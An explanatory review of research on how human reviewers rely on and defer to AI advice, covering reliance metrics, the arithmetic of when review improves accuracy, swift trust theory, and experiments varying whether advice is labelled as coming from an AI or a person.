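# How far human reviewers defer to AI outputs, and whether their deference follows the AI's reliability

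## What it means to defer to an AI while checking it

Human oversight of AI means having a person check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. The European AI Act calls for it in high-stakes applications (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*). To study how well people do this, researchers mostly use small, repeatable tasks. In one task from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a crowd worker reads a hotel review, marks it as genuine or fake, and rates her confidence. She then sees the AI's prediction, for example that the review is fake, and can keep or change her answer. She earns 12 cents for each correct final answer.

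Suppose she had marked the review as genuine. Either she or the AI is wrong, and nothing on the screen shows which. She can read the review again, or she can reason that the software has probably seen more fake reviews than she has and accept its answer. She has little reason to trust her own judgment, because participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

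### Trust, reliance and deference

In an oversight task, a person judges an AI's output and can accept, change or reject it. Reliance is the observable act of using or following the output. Deference is narrower, and means letting the output replace one's own judgement. Suppose a participant is judging whether a guest's review is genuine, and the AI disagrees with her. If the disagreement prompts her to reread the review, and she changes her answer after spotting a phrase that no real guest would write, she has relied on the AI but not deferred to it. If she changes her answer because she thinks the AI probably knows best, she has done both. The two cases look identical in the data. Experiments record reliance, so researchers have to infer deference from it.

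Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Some researchers apply the same terms to overall acceptance rates. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, for instance, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) speak of over-reliance when people accept a larger share of the outputs than the AI gets right. Measured this way, a reviewer who accepts 90% of the outputs of a 90%-accurate system neither over-relies nor under-relies, but may still be accepting most of the wrong outputs and rejecting some of the right ones.

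Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. It can cause over-reliance, but over-reliance can also occur without it. A person who accepts a wrong output when she has no evidence either way has made a mistake without showing automation bias, and accepting the output may well have been her best option.

Calibration is the match between how much a reviewer defers to a system and how reliable that system is. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is the ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones. A reviewer can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. For example, someone may know that a weather forecast is right nine days in ten but be unable to tell which days it will be wrong.

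Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to a source because one expects it to perform. It can exist before the source has done anything, which researchers who study temporary teams call swift trust. People's trust in a source can also differ from how they act on its advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust her bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still her best option. She might also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes accepting vulnerability from acting on advice. Schoeffer and colleagues make the strongest claim, that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what a person does.

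Trust questionnaires and counts of accepted outputs measure different things, and their results can diverge, as they did in the hotel-review experiment. Its questionnaire had four items, such as "I think I can trust the AI", rated on a seven-point scale. Half of the participants saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced its prediction. Average trust was nearly the same without the highlights (4.45) as with them (4.40). But among participants who first answered wrongly and then received correct advice, the share who adopted it was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them.

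In that experiment, people with higher trust scores adopted more advice, both right and wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between a trust scale and agreement with an AI's recommendations, so the scale accounts for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Some studies measure intentions rather than behavior. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), for example, records how willing participants say they are to rely on a system in later tasks.

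### First answer, advice, final answer

In the hotel-review task, as in most of this research, the person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, then answers again. Psychologists developed this two-step design to study advice between people and called it the judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is whoever has the final say. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that used objective counts to measure whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this design.

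In a yes-or-no task, each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues keep the four in which the person and the AI initially disagree.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right advice adopted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right advice refused (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice refused |
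| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong advice adopted (over-reliance) |

In the other four combinations, the participant's first answer matches the AI's, so her final answer can't show whether she relied on it. If she marks a review as fake, the AI predicts fake and she keeps her answer, she may have followed the AI, followed her own judgement or not read the advice. If she abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, she has followed neither the AI nor her own first judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to a task with three options, in which lay people decide whether a fictitious patient has a cold, influenza or dengue fever. In that task, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, a case the four outcomes don't cover.

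Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that people adopt when their first answer was wrong:

*relative AI reliance = right advice adopted ÷ (right advice adopted + right advice refused)*

Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that they refuse when their first answer was right:

*relative self-reliance = wrong advice refused ÷ (wrong advice refused + wrong advice adopted)*

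A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both ratios. They need to be read together, because a stubborn person scores high on self-reliance without any skill. Participants who saw no highlights adopted 28.1% of wrong advice and 29.6% of right advice, so they changed their minds almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. This makes it hard to believe Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation that refusing the other 71.9% of wrong advice is a sign that people could recognise it to a high degree. With the highlights, participants adopted 30.6% of wrong advice and 38.9% of right advice, which suggests some ability to tell them apart, although the rise in adopted right advice only just reached statistical significance.

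Berger and colleagues found a clearer gap in a much larger body of data, over 41,000 judgements in ten datasets on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake news headlines. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones only weakly, and they mostly kept their own.

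Other common measures show even less. Raees and Papangelis list final accuracy (16 of the 22 studies), the share of cases in which people agree with the AI (8 studies) and the share in which they switch to its answer (8 studies). A high rate of agreement may mean that people defer, or that they and the AI are both good at the task. Researchers also have no agreed rate of acceptance that would count as correct, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* points out, so they look instead at whether the output, and sometimes the person's own first answer, was right.

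The two-step design changes the task, because someone who has already worked through a case has an opinion before seeing the advice and may cling to it. Schemmer and colleagues suspect this helps explain why their participants adopted so little correct advice. At work, many reviewers never form an unaided answer, because they see the AI's output first. Figures from the two-step design therefore probably understate how readily people accept an output in ordinary use. Of the 22 studies, 20 also used novices as participants, seven used a simulated AI, and almost all set tasks with one fixed right answer, which a summary or an essay from a language model often lacks.

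### From acceptance to accuracy

When there is no first answer to compare with, researchers who know which outputs were right can still measure the share of right outputs that a reviewer accepts and the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends analyzing these rates with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, or how well someone tells right from wrong, from the criterion, or how much evidence she wants before she accepts an output. To calculate sensitivity (written *d′*), researchers convert both rates to standard normal scores and subtract the score for wrong outputs from the score for right ones. Sensitivity is zero if she accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, however cautious she is.

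An experiment can report better reliance on AI advice even if people have not become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). This counts as a gain on the study's overall score for appropriate reliance. But the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart. The result would be the same if explanations made people slightly more willing to accept any advice.

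A little algebra shows what each of these quantities does to the final result. Let *r* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and *m* the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. Whatever she rejects she has to redo, and her own answer is right with probability *q*. The right outputs that she accepts contribute *r·h* to final accuracy. The wrong outputs that she accepts contribute nothing. Her pile of rejects contains *r*(1−*h*) right outputs and (1−*r*)(1−*m*) wrong ones, and she gets a share *q* of that pile right. Final accuracy *A* is therefore

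*A = r·h + q·[r(1−h) + (1−r)(1−m)]*

Using a single *q* assumes that the reviewer does equally well on rejected cases whether the AI was right or wrong. That cannot hold in a yes-or-no task, where rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one, so she is right exactly when the AI was wrong. The formula then simplifies to *r·h* + (1−*r*)(1−*m*), the version Schoeffer and colleagues use. A single *q* suits work in which rejecting an output means producing another, such as a translation or a piece of code. Even there it is a simplification, because cases that an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. In cases where an unaided person and the AI disagreed, Berger and colleagues found that a second unaided person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong.

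For example, an AI that is right 90% of the time (*r* = 0.9) might produce 100 outputs for a reviewer who gets 60% of rejected cases right (*q* = 0.6).

| What the reviewer accepts | Right outputs accepted, of 90 | Wrong outputs accepted, of 10 | Right answers among the rejects | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90 | 10 | none rejected | 90% |
| 90 outputs at random | 81 | 9 | 6 of 10 | 87% |
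| 90 outputs, with some skill | 86 | 4 | 6 of 10 | 92% |

The last two reviewers have the same acceptance rate, and an auditor who saw only that rate could not tell them apart. They also do equally well on what they redo. The five points between them come entirely from what they let through. (With 0.71 and 0.47 in place of the single 0.6, the results are 87.9% and 91.7%, so the simplification does little harm here.)

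The reviewer who picks at random is well calibrated by one standard, because she accepts 90% of the output of a system that is right 90% of the time. Yet the result is worse than if she had not reviewed the output at all. Setting *h* and *m* to the same value *a* turns the formula into *A = q + a(r−q)*, so as long as the AI is better than she is, every extra output she accepts at random raises the expected result. Schoeffer makes the same observation in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, where people who cannot tell right advice from wrong increase their expected accuracy by adhering "blindly" to more of it. Matching overall deference to reliability therefore helps only when the reviewer rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones.

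How much more often follows from subtracting *r*, the result of accepting everything, from *A*. Review beats blind acceptance only if

*q(1−r)(1−m) > (1−q)r(1−h)*

The errors the reviewer corrects are on the left, and the good outputs she rejects and then gets wrong are on the right. The skilled reviewer in the example corrects 3.6 errors on average and replaces 1.6 good outputs with wrong ones, a net gain of two. The random reviewer corrects 0.6 errors and replaces 3.6 good outputs with wrong ones.

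Rearranged, the condition sets a minimum for (1−*m*)/(1−*h*), which is how many times more often she must reject a wrong output than a right one. That minimum is (1−*q*)/*q* multiplied by *r*/(1−*r*), the odds that the AI is right, and those odds climb very fast as *r* nears 1. With *q* still at 0.6:

| AI accuracy | Times more often she must reject a wrong output than a right one | Right outputs she can afford to reject if she catches 60% of the errors | Most that a perfect eye for errors could add |
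|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.6 | 39% | 18 points |
| 90% | 6 | 10% | 6 points |
| 95% | 12.7 | 4.7% | 3 points |
| 99% | 66 | 0.9% | 0.6 points |

A reviewer who improves the results of a 70%-accurate system can therefore worsen those of its successor, even if she is as good at her job as before. The values in the last column also fall, so she has less to gain, and she has less room for false alarms.

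Yes-or-no tasks have a similar limit. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people cannot beat the AI if they accept less than 2*r* − 1 of its outputs, where *r* is the share the AI gets right. This minimum is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Someone who rejects more than twice as many outputs as there are errors must be rejecting more right answers than wrong ones. Above the minimum, accuracy still depends heavily on which outputs a person accepts. Someone who accepts seven out of ten outputs from a 70%-accurate AI can finish anywhere between 40% and 100% correct.

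*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the question of whether an AI that performs at a superhuman level should operate alone. If accuracy is the only concern, the inequality gives the answer for any reviewer whose *h*, *m* and *q* are known. But accuracy counts a missed tumour and a needless biopsy as one error each, and a hospital may care far more about one than the other. Berger and colleagues also note that the law can hold a human expert accountable, but not an algorithm.

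For the two-step design, Schemmer and colleagues derive a parallel condition. The person and the AI together beat the AI alone only if people refuse wrong advice in more cases than they refuse right advice, assuming people keep their first answer when the AI agrees with it. In the averages from Berger and colleagues, wrong advice met a right first answer in 13% of all cases, and people refused it 80% of the time, which saved about 10 answers in every 100. Right advice met a wrong first answer in 21% of cases, and people refused it 66% of the time, which lost about 14. By this rough arithmetic, giving people the final say lowered accuracy by three or four points compared with the AI alone, although in some datasets people with advice did better than the AI.

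## Swift trust theory and how trust forms before there is evidence

A reviewer who uses an AI tool for the first time has to decide how far to rely on it before she knows how often it is right. Members of newly formed work teams have the same problem with each other. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, argued that members of temporary groups often act from the first day as if they already trusted each other, which they called swift trust. Most older theories imply that strangers should trust each other very little, because they describe trust as building slowly, with people taking small risks on each other at first and larger ones as the others prove reliable.

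Thompson (2014), in *Swift trust*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, describes temporary groups as those whose members have no history together, meet for one purpose and a limited time, and do not expect to work together again. The originators of the idea called such groups "organizational one-night stands", according to Blomqvist and Cook in *Swift Trust*. Members presume that everyone in the group gained the necessary experience elsewhere, so they don't ask each other for proof. The idea is loosely defined. Thompson points out that one of the original examples is film directors who take the same crew from project to project, though they are no longer strangers after the first film.

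### From category to action

Suppose a government assembles a team after a flood. The logistics officer has an hour to decide where to send her trucks, and a hydrologist she has never met tells her that one road will stay dry overnight. Swift trust theory divides her decision into five steps.

1. She has no time to look into his record, and waiting for evidence would have its own cost, because the trucks would stand idle.
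2. She sorts him into a category. He is "the hydrologist", and she knows that before she knows anything else about him.
3. She imports an expectation from her past dealings with the category. The hydrologists she has worked with knew their rivers.
4. She acts on the expectation and sends the trucks. Colleagues who see this take it as a sign that he is reliable, and start to rely on him too.
5. She finds out whether the road stayed dry and adjusts her opinion of him.

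In *How to create trust quickly*, Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2020) describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which people who act as if trust were already in place can help to create it. The final step, adjusting that trust to the evidence, is less dependable. Thompson quotes the 1996 chapter's prediction that people under time pressure will "look for data that confirm their initial categorizations". If the road floods, for example, the officer may blame freak weather and think no less of the hydrologist.

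Meyerson and colleagues also proposed that trust forms faster when workers come from a small pool, are more vulnerable to each other, and deal with each other through their roles rather than as personalities. They expected inconsistent behaviour or blurred roles to weaken it. They also expected swift trust to be most likely when members depend on each other moderately. If members hardly depend on each other, Thompson explains, they don't need trust. If they depend on each other heavily, there is "too little data for too high stakes".

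### What strangers go by

Roderick Kramer, one of the theory's originators, surveyed the different forms of trust in organisations in *Trust and distrust in organizations* (1999). Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust in Face-to-Face and Virtual Team Members*, take six bases of trust from Kramer's work and argue that people can bring five of them to a first meeting. Strangers lack the sixth, a history of dealings with each other. The last column of the table gives possible counterparts for someone reviewing the output of unfamiliar software.

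| Basis | What the trust rests on | Between people | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | A position and the training it implies | An accountant must be good with numbers | The maker sells the tool as a radiology assistant |
| Rule | Shared procedures that make behaviour predictable | Both sides follow the usual terms of a contract | The employer has an approval procedure for new tools |
| Third party | The word of someone already trusted | A friend vouches for a new colleague | A colleague recommends the tool |
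| Disposition | The truster's own readiness to trust | She thinks most people keep their promises | She expects technology to work |
| Category | A group to which the stranger seems to belong | They share a profession, a gender or a home town | The tool is "an AI", or carries a familiar brand |

Unlike the other sources of early trust, disposition contains no information about the stranger, but it is a large part of the theory of initial trust that McKnight, Cummings and Chervany published in 1998. Miles (2016) summarises their model in *Trust Development and Performance in Self-Managed Teams*. Initial trust comes from institutions, whose roles and norms make a situation look normal, from cognitive processes, chiefly sorting people into categories, and from disposition. Disposition consists of faith in humanity, which is the belief that people in general deserve trust, and a trusting stance,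 which is a willingness to depend on others even when they may not deserve it, because depending on people usually turns out well. A reviewer with a trusting stance might accept an output without any particular belief that it is right.

Researchers often treat role and category as the same thing, but Kroeger and colleagues try to separate them. The role is a person's job in the team, such as engineer. The institutional category is the backing for that role, such as a degree, a certificate or membership of a professional body. Kramer's account of role-based trust combines the two. In his view, people trust the individual engineer less than they trust the system of expertise that trains engineers and holds them to the standards of the job.

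A category can also include the person doing the judging. People tend to credit members of their own group with good qualities, including honesty, and Robert and colleagues note that the group can be based on something as arbitrary as shirt colour or random assignment. They expect the effect to be stronger when people communicate through computers, because people then have fewer personal details to weigh against group membership. A similarity cue is a sign that the source resembles the reviewer in group, style, values or judgement. A category cue is a sign of what kind of thing the source is, such as "colleague", "specialist" or "AI".

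The two kinds of cue can conflict. The logistics officer needs the hydrologist because his training differs from hers. Another logistics officer would seem more familiar to her but would know no more about the river than she does. Temporary groups exist largely to combine different skills, and Thompson lists diverse expertise among the conditions for swift trust, provided every member recognises that the others' skills are necessary.

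That recognition can be missing. Thompson's team interviewed Canadian soldiers and civil servants who had worked together on the mission in Afghanistan. They heard that some soldiers were surprised by how young the civilians were and inferred that they lacked expertise, and that some civilians knew little about the education of military officers. Civilians felt they had to prove their competence before the soldiers would pay attention to them. A profession therefore signals competence only to people who know what it involves.

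### Three fictional students and a false test

Robert and colleagues tested how much disposition and similarity affect trust before and after people have seen any behaviour. They recruited 203 business undergraduates at an American state university. The participants looked at eight optical illusions by M. C. Escher and reported which image they saw first in each. Whatever they answered, the experimenters told them that they were "grounding-oriented", meaning that they take in the whole picture before the details. To measure in-group bias, the experimenters then asked how far they agreed that grounding-oriented people are more trustworthy, more honest and better at tasks than "figural-oriented" people. A few more questions, such as whether most people do what they say they will do, measured their disposition to trust.

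She then read about Tom, Jane and Peter, three fictional students with similar backgrounds who were about to start a project together. Tom was grounding-oriented like her, and the other two were figural-oriented. She rated how much she trusted each of them and how risky the project seemed. Then she read a record of the team at work. Peter's work was skilled, but he delivered it late and showed no concern for the others. Jane kept her promises, but her work had errors. Tom was considerate to the others but showed little ability or integrity. She then rated all three again with a new project in mind.

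The table gives the strength of each influence on how trustworthy participants thought the characters were. A coefficient (β) of 0.3 means that when the influence rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same, trust rises by 0.3 standard deviations.

| Influence on trust | Before seeing behaviour | After seeing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | 0.317 | 0.034 (not significant) |
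| In-group bias | 0.132 | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Perceived ability | not yet measured | 0.422 |
| Perceived integrity | not yet measured | 0.298 |
| Perceived benevolence | not yet measured | 0.138 |

At first, trust depended more on the participant's general disposition than on group membership, though neither explained much. Judging by the simple correlations, disposition accounted for about 11% of the variation in initial trust and in-group bias for about 2%. Once participants had read how the characters behaved, both influences nearly disappeared, and ability mattered most.

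The study also asked how willing participants were to rely on each character, for instance by handing him or her complete responsibility for the project. Willingness in the first round still predicted willingness in the second, with a coefficient of 0.217, after accounting for the second-round judgement of trust and risk. Robert and colleagues conclude that early judgements influence how people interpret later behaviour. That is plausible, but the result may also reflect consistent answering habits. Participants answered the same questions twice within 45 minutes, and someone who gives high ratings the first time will probably do so again.

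The 0.132 coefficient describes how trust varied with the strength of a participant's stated bias. It does not measure the effect of the false label, because every participant received the same label and the study had no comparison group without it. It is also based on pooled ratings of all three characters, so it does not measure how much more participants trusted Tom than the other two. The analysis treats each participant's three ratings as separate cases, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than a sample of 203 people can justify.

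Vignettes like these are attractive mainly because they give every participant identical information. But nobody in the study joined a team, sent an email to a teammate or lost marks because Peter was late. Robert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis on reactions to decisions in which studies with and without vignettes found nearly the same correlations (0.34 and 0.33). That is reassuring about the method in general, but it is weaker evidence that results from 22-year-old students apply to nurses or claims handlers. The written record also made each character's strengths and faults easy to see, including the errors in Jane's work, whereas a person who reviews an AI's output has to find the errors herself.

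### Early trust in working teams

To study real temporary teams, Kroeger and colleagues surveyed 172 project managers, mostly through a British professional association, about the early stages of the last project each had completed. The survey covered seven possible bases of swift trust, and two stood out. Managers who remembered clear roles also remembered more early trust in their teammates' ability (β = 0.50), integrity (0.45) and benevolence (0.24). Managers who had thought they would probably work with the same people again also reported more trust of all three kinds (0.29, 0.31 and 0.43). A good reputation predicted trust in ability only, and weakly (0.16).

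Certificates and professional memberships predicted none of the three. Disposition, the strongest early influence in the student experiment, also predicted none of them once the analysis accounted for the other bases and the managers' circumstances. Acting as if trust were in place, the behaviour the theory started from, did not predict them either. All the answers came from one questionnaire about a finished project, so managers whose projects went well may have remembered both the roles and the early trust too favourably. The importance of future work does not fit well with the idea that members of temporary groups never expect to meet again, though it agrees with the proposal that trust forms faster in a small labour pool.

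Researchers disagree about how long swift trust lasts. In *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, Jarvenpaa and Leidner (1999) followed teams whose members lived in different places and cultures and worked together entirely through computers. Some form of swift trust seemed to arise, but it looked very fragile and short-lived. According to Thompson, Meyerson and colleagues had expected swift trust to be fairly resilient and to give way only after a serious violation, since busy people with a deadline have no time to dwell on small lapses. Each view may be right for some teams, but Jarvenpaa and Leidner's study is a series of descriptive cases, so it cannot show how common either pattern is.

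Trust that survives contrary evidence may be the worse problem. Miles surveyed and observed 96 self-managed teams during a 15-week project. Early trust was higher among people who resembled their teammates demographically or who generally trusted others readily. Teams with high early trust performed worse overall than teams that built trust slowly. Miles's explanation is that people who trust early pay too little attention to signs that their trust is mistaken, which makes it easier for teammates to do less than their share.

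Changes in trust over time in these teams partly fit that explanation. A team's performance did not predict how much its members trusted the team afterwards, but uneven contributions lowered their trust. Members apparently reacted more to who did the work than to its quality. High trust late in the project was associated with better use of past success, so trust was not harmful in itself. Trust levels were not assigned, however, so something else about the trusting teams may have held them back. Robert and colleagues cite earlier studies in which teams with high swift trust did better, and Miles cites a 2001 review that found no consistent direct effect of trust on performance.

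### When a cue deserves weight

How much weight people give a cue and how much it deserves are separate matters. The lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik keeps them apart. A person wants to judge something that she can't observe directly, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and she has to do it through cues that she can observe, such as its length or the number of superlatives. Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and the truth. Cue use is the correlation between the cue and her judgement. If she relies on one cue, and nothing else connects her judgement with the truth, then the correlation between her judgement and the truth is the product of the two:

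*accuracy of judgement = cue validity × cue use*

If the number of superlatives has a validity of 0.5 and a use of 0.8, her judgements correlate with the truth at 0.4. If its validity is zero, her accuracy is zero too, whatever weight she gives it. The perceptual styles in the student experiment had zero validity, because the experimenters gave everyone the same result. Participants who favoured grounding-oriented people gained nothing by it, and would have been favouring Tom, who turned out to show little ability.

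Schlicker and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. A person's estimate of a system is accurate when the cues are relevant and available, and when she detects them and uses them properly. A diagnostic tool's error rate on a hospital's own patients is highly relevant, but a radiologist can't use it if the supplier keeps it confidential. It also doesn't help her if it is deep in a manual she never opens, or if she reads it but gives more weight to the brand. The model has a second level, at which one person's estimate of a system influences other people's. This is the third-party basis of trust again, so a good opinion of a tool can spread through a hospital without anyone collecting new evidence.

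### A label that all outputs share

Whether a cue is valid depends on what a reviewer wants to predict with it. The label "AI", a brand name or a description such as "trained by specialists" may help her estimate how often a system is right, but it can't help her tell which outputs are wrong, because it is the same for all of them.

A reviewer who goes by the label alone is like the random reviewer in the earlier example. She accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, *a*, so her final accuracy is *a·r + q(1−a)*, where *r* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is her own accuracy on the cases she redoes. She does best by accepting everything if the AI is more accurate than she is and nothing if it is less accurate, so the label can only help her choose between those two options.

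Suppose that a reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones and gets 60% of the cases she redoes right. A reassuring label leads her to accept 90% of a system's outputs instead of 70%. If the system is right 90% of the time, the label raises her final accuracy from 81% to 87%, but if the system is right half the time, the label lowers it from 53% to 51%. An experiment with only the better system would show that the label improved her work.

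A label is useful if it separates good systems from bad ones well enough to change what a reviewer should do. Suppose half of the available tools are right 90% of the time and half are right 50% of the time, and half of all tools are labeled "specialist". The reviewer gets 60% of cases right when she redoes them herself.

| How often the label correctly marks a tool as good or bad | Her best policy | Final accuracy |
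|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | Accept everything from every tool | 70% |
| 70% | Accept everything from every tool | 70% |
| 80% | Accept everything from labelled tools, redo the rest | 71% |
| 100% | Accept everything from labelled tools, redo the rest | 75% |

A label that is correct 70% of the time has real validity, and it still adds nothing. Tools without it are right 62% of the time on average, which is better than her own 60%, so she should accept their outputs too. At 80%, the unlabelled tools drop to 58% and it becomes worth her while to redo their work. (In a yes-or-no task, her choice depends on whether the AI is right more than half the time, and the best share is again all or nothing.)

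A label can still help a reviewer judge individual outputs when its relevance varies from case to case. If she knows that a tool specialises in skin disease, she has reason to accept its view of a rash sooner than its view of a fracture. A label may also change how carefully she reads. If the word "AI" makes her reread the hotel review, she may find evidence she would otherwise have missed, and that evidence will lead her to accept right and wrong outputs at different rates. A reassuring label can instead make her stop reading.

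Professional titles share the same basic limitation, since a patient can't use a doctor's medical licence to tell her good diagnoses from her bad ones. But the licence can be a fairly valid cue to her average quality, because institutions require her to pass examinations to get it and can revoke it for serious failures. Employers then select again from the people who hold one. One of Thompson's conditions for swift trust is that a respected leader picks the group's members, which makes membership evidence of skill. A doctor can also recognise a case outside her field and refer the patient to someone else, which prevents some of the errors she would be likely to make.

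"AI" has no comparable entry requirement. The category covers a spam filter, a chess program and a large language model, and success with one is a poor guide to another. A product can also keep its name after its developer has replaced the model behind it, so a reviewer may trust the new model because an earlier one was reliable. Narrower labels could be better guides. If a hospital approves tools only after testing them on its own patients, the label "approved" has some validity there, as a licence does, but it has none if the hospital approves whatever it buys. People may not use a cue even when institutions have backed it. In Kroeger and colleagues' survey, certificates did not predict managers' early trust.

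### From teammates to machines

Swift trust theory is about people who depend on each other, whereas a machine doesn't depend on its reviewer, and some philosophers would reject the comparison for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who relies on an alarm clock doesn't trust it, because a broken clock can disappoint her but cannot betray her. She also doesn't trust people if she monitors and constrains them so closely that they have no chance to prove trustworthy. On this account, a careful reviewer doesn't trust software, both because it cannot betray her and because she checks it so closely. Robert and colleagues use a broader definition of trust that is common in organisational research, a willingness to be vulnerable. A reviewer can have that attitude towards software whether or not the software has any attitude towards her.

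Even on the broader definition, parts of the theory don't transfer to AI. The hydrologist may take more care because the team is counting on him and a sloppy forecast could lose him his next job. A fraud detector with fixed settings has no career at risk, and it gives the same output whether or not its reviewer trusts it. Its developer has a reputation to protect, which is a reason to make the product good overall, but that doesn't help a reviewer judge a particular case. Of the two bases for trust that mattered most to the project managers, clear roles and the prospect of working together again, only roles have an obvious equivalent in software.

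Thompson explains that people who distrust their teammates spend a great deal of time and effort monitoring them, and that trust frees this effort for the task. In an oversight task, however, the reviewer's job is to monitor the system. Saving that effort through swift trust would be a failure of review, even though it would look like efficient teamwork under the theory.

The early steps need neither mutual dependence nor a partner who can respond. A reviewer under time pressure, with forty cases to clear before lunch, can sort a tool into a category, carry over her expectations from the last one she used, and look for signs that she was right. The final step, adjusting those expectations, is the most likely to fail. The logistics officer learns by morning whether the road flooded, and participants in the student experiment could read what each character had done wrong. A claims handler who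 misses an error in a recommendation may never hear about it, in which case it looks to her like another success. Her first impression of the tool could then last much longer than the students' first impressions of Tom, Jane and Peter.

The theory also doesn't specify whether that first impression will be favorable. Thompson notes that the same quick sorting can produce "swift distrust" when people expect little of a category. Some reviewers associate "AI" with speed and consistency, and others associate it with invented facts. The theory predicts that the label will influence both groups before they have seen any results, but not necessarily in the same way.

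## Experiments that change only the apparent source of the advice

The experiment with Tom, Jane and Peter had no comparison group for its false label, but other experiments have one. Researchers prepare one piece of advice, show it to everyone, and let chance decide whether a participant reads that a person or a machine produced it. Suppose 200 people see the same hotel review with the same verdict, "fake". For half of them the verdict comes from "an experienced moderator", and for the other half from "an AI". If 60 people in the first group accept it and 70 in the second, the best estimate is that the label changed ten decisions in every hundred. (Chance alone could produce a gap of that size in groups this small, so real experiments usually need more people.)

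A name, a voice, a face or a job title can also serve as the cue. The method works only if nothing but the cue changes. This is easy to arrange in print but much harder in a live conversation, where people may behave differently once they know how they have been labelled.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran the most direct test of this kind on an oversight task, asking 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a mark that was always wrong. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise in her own subject, a list of which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10 attributed either to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. The 5 was too harsh in half of the cases, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the rest, where only one was correct and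 the fair mark was 2.

She then entered the mark she thought the work deserved. The researchers measured the gap between her mark and the fair one, regardless of which was higher. The gap was three points for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged and zero for one who followed the list.

| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
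| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, with an interval from about 8% to 36%. This estimate compares teachers of the same subject and county and adjusts for traits such as age, experience and how generously they had marked a practice exercise. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. Teachers saw a randomly assigned label, so both figures are reasonable estimates of the same effect.

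When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues also analysed both scenarios together and report that the label's effect differed significantly between them. A rough calculation from the two separate intervals, assuming the groups are independent, gives a difference of 0.41 points with a margin of 0.56 either way, which does not rule out zero.

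The comparison between harsh and lenient marks is also harder to interpret than the comparison between labels. The proposed mark was 5 in both scenarios, but the student's work differed, so teachers saw a good script in the harsh scenario and a poor one in the lenient scenario. They may have treated the label differently because of the quality of the work rather than the direction of the error.

Much of the error remained whether the proposed mark was attributed to an AI or a colleague. The average gap under the colleague label was 46% of the original three-point error when the mark was harsh and 64% when it was lenient, compared with 53% and 60% under the AI label. Replacing the AI with a colleague would therefore have removed only a small part of the problem. Deference to the proposed mark may not explain all of the rest either. Some teachers may have wanted to give a weak student a little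 more than 2 anyway, and the experiment can't rule this out because no group marked the work without seeing a 5 first.

The list of correct answers makes this a fairly pure case of automation bias, since the evidence against the mark was on the page. It also makes the task unlike ordinary marking, in which teachers have to find the errors themselves. Participants had little at stake, because completing the survey earned a charity €0.50 and no real student received the mark. Half of the participants finished the survey in 7.2 minutes or less. They may have missed errors under both labels because they rushed, though haste would not by itself explain a difference between the labels.

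Because every proposed mark was wrong, the experiment measured only over-reliance. It cannot show whether teachers would also have kept more correct marks if these were labelled as an AI's, so it cannot show whether the label would lower their accuracy overall.

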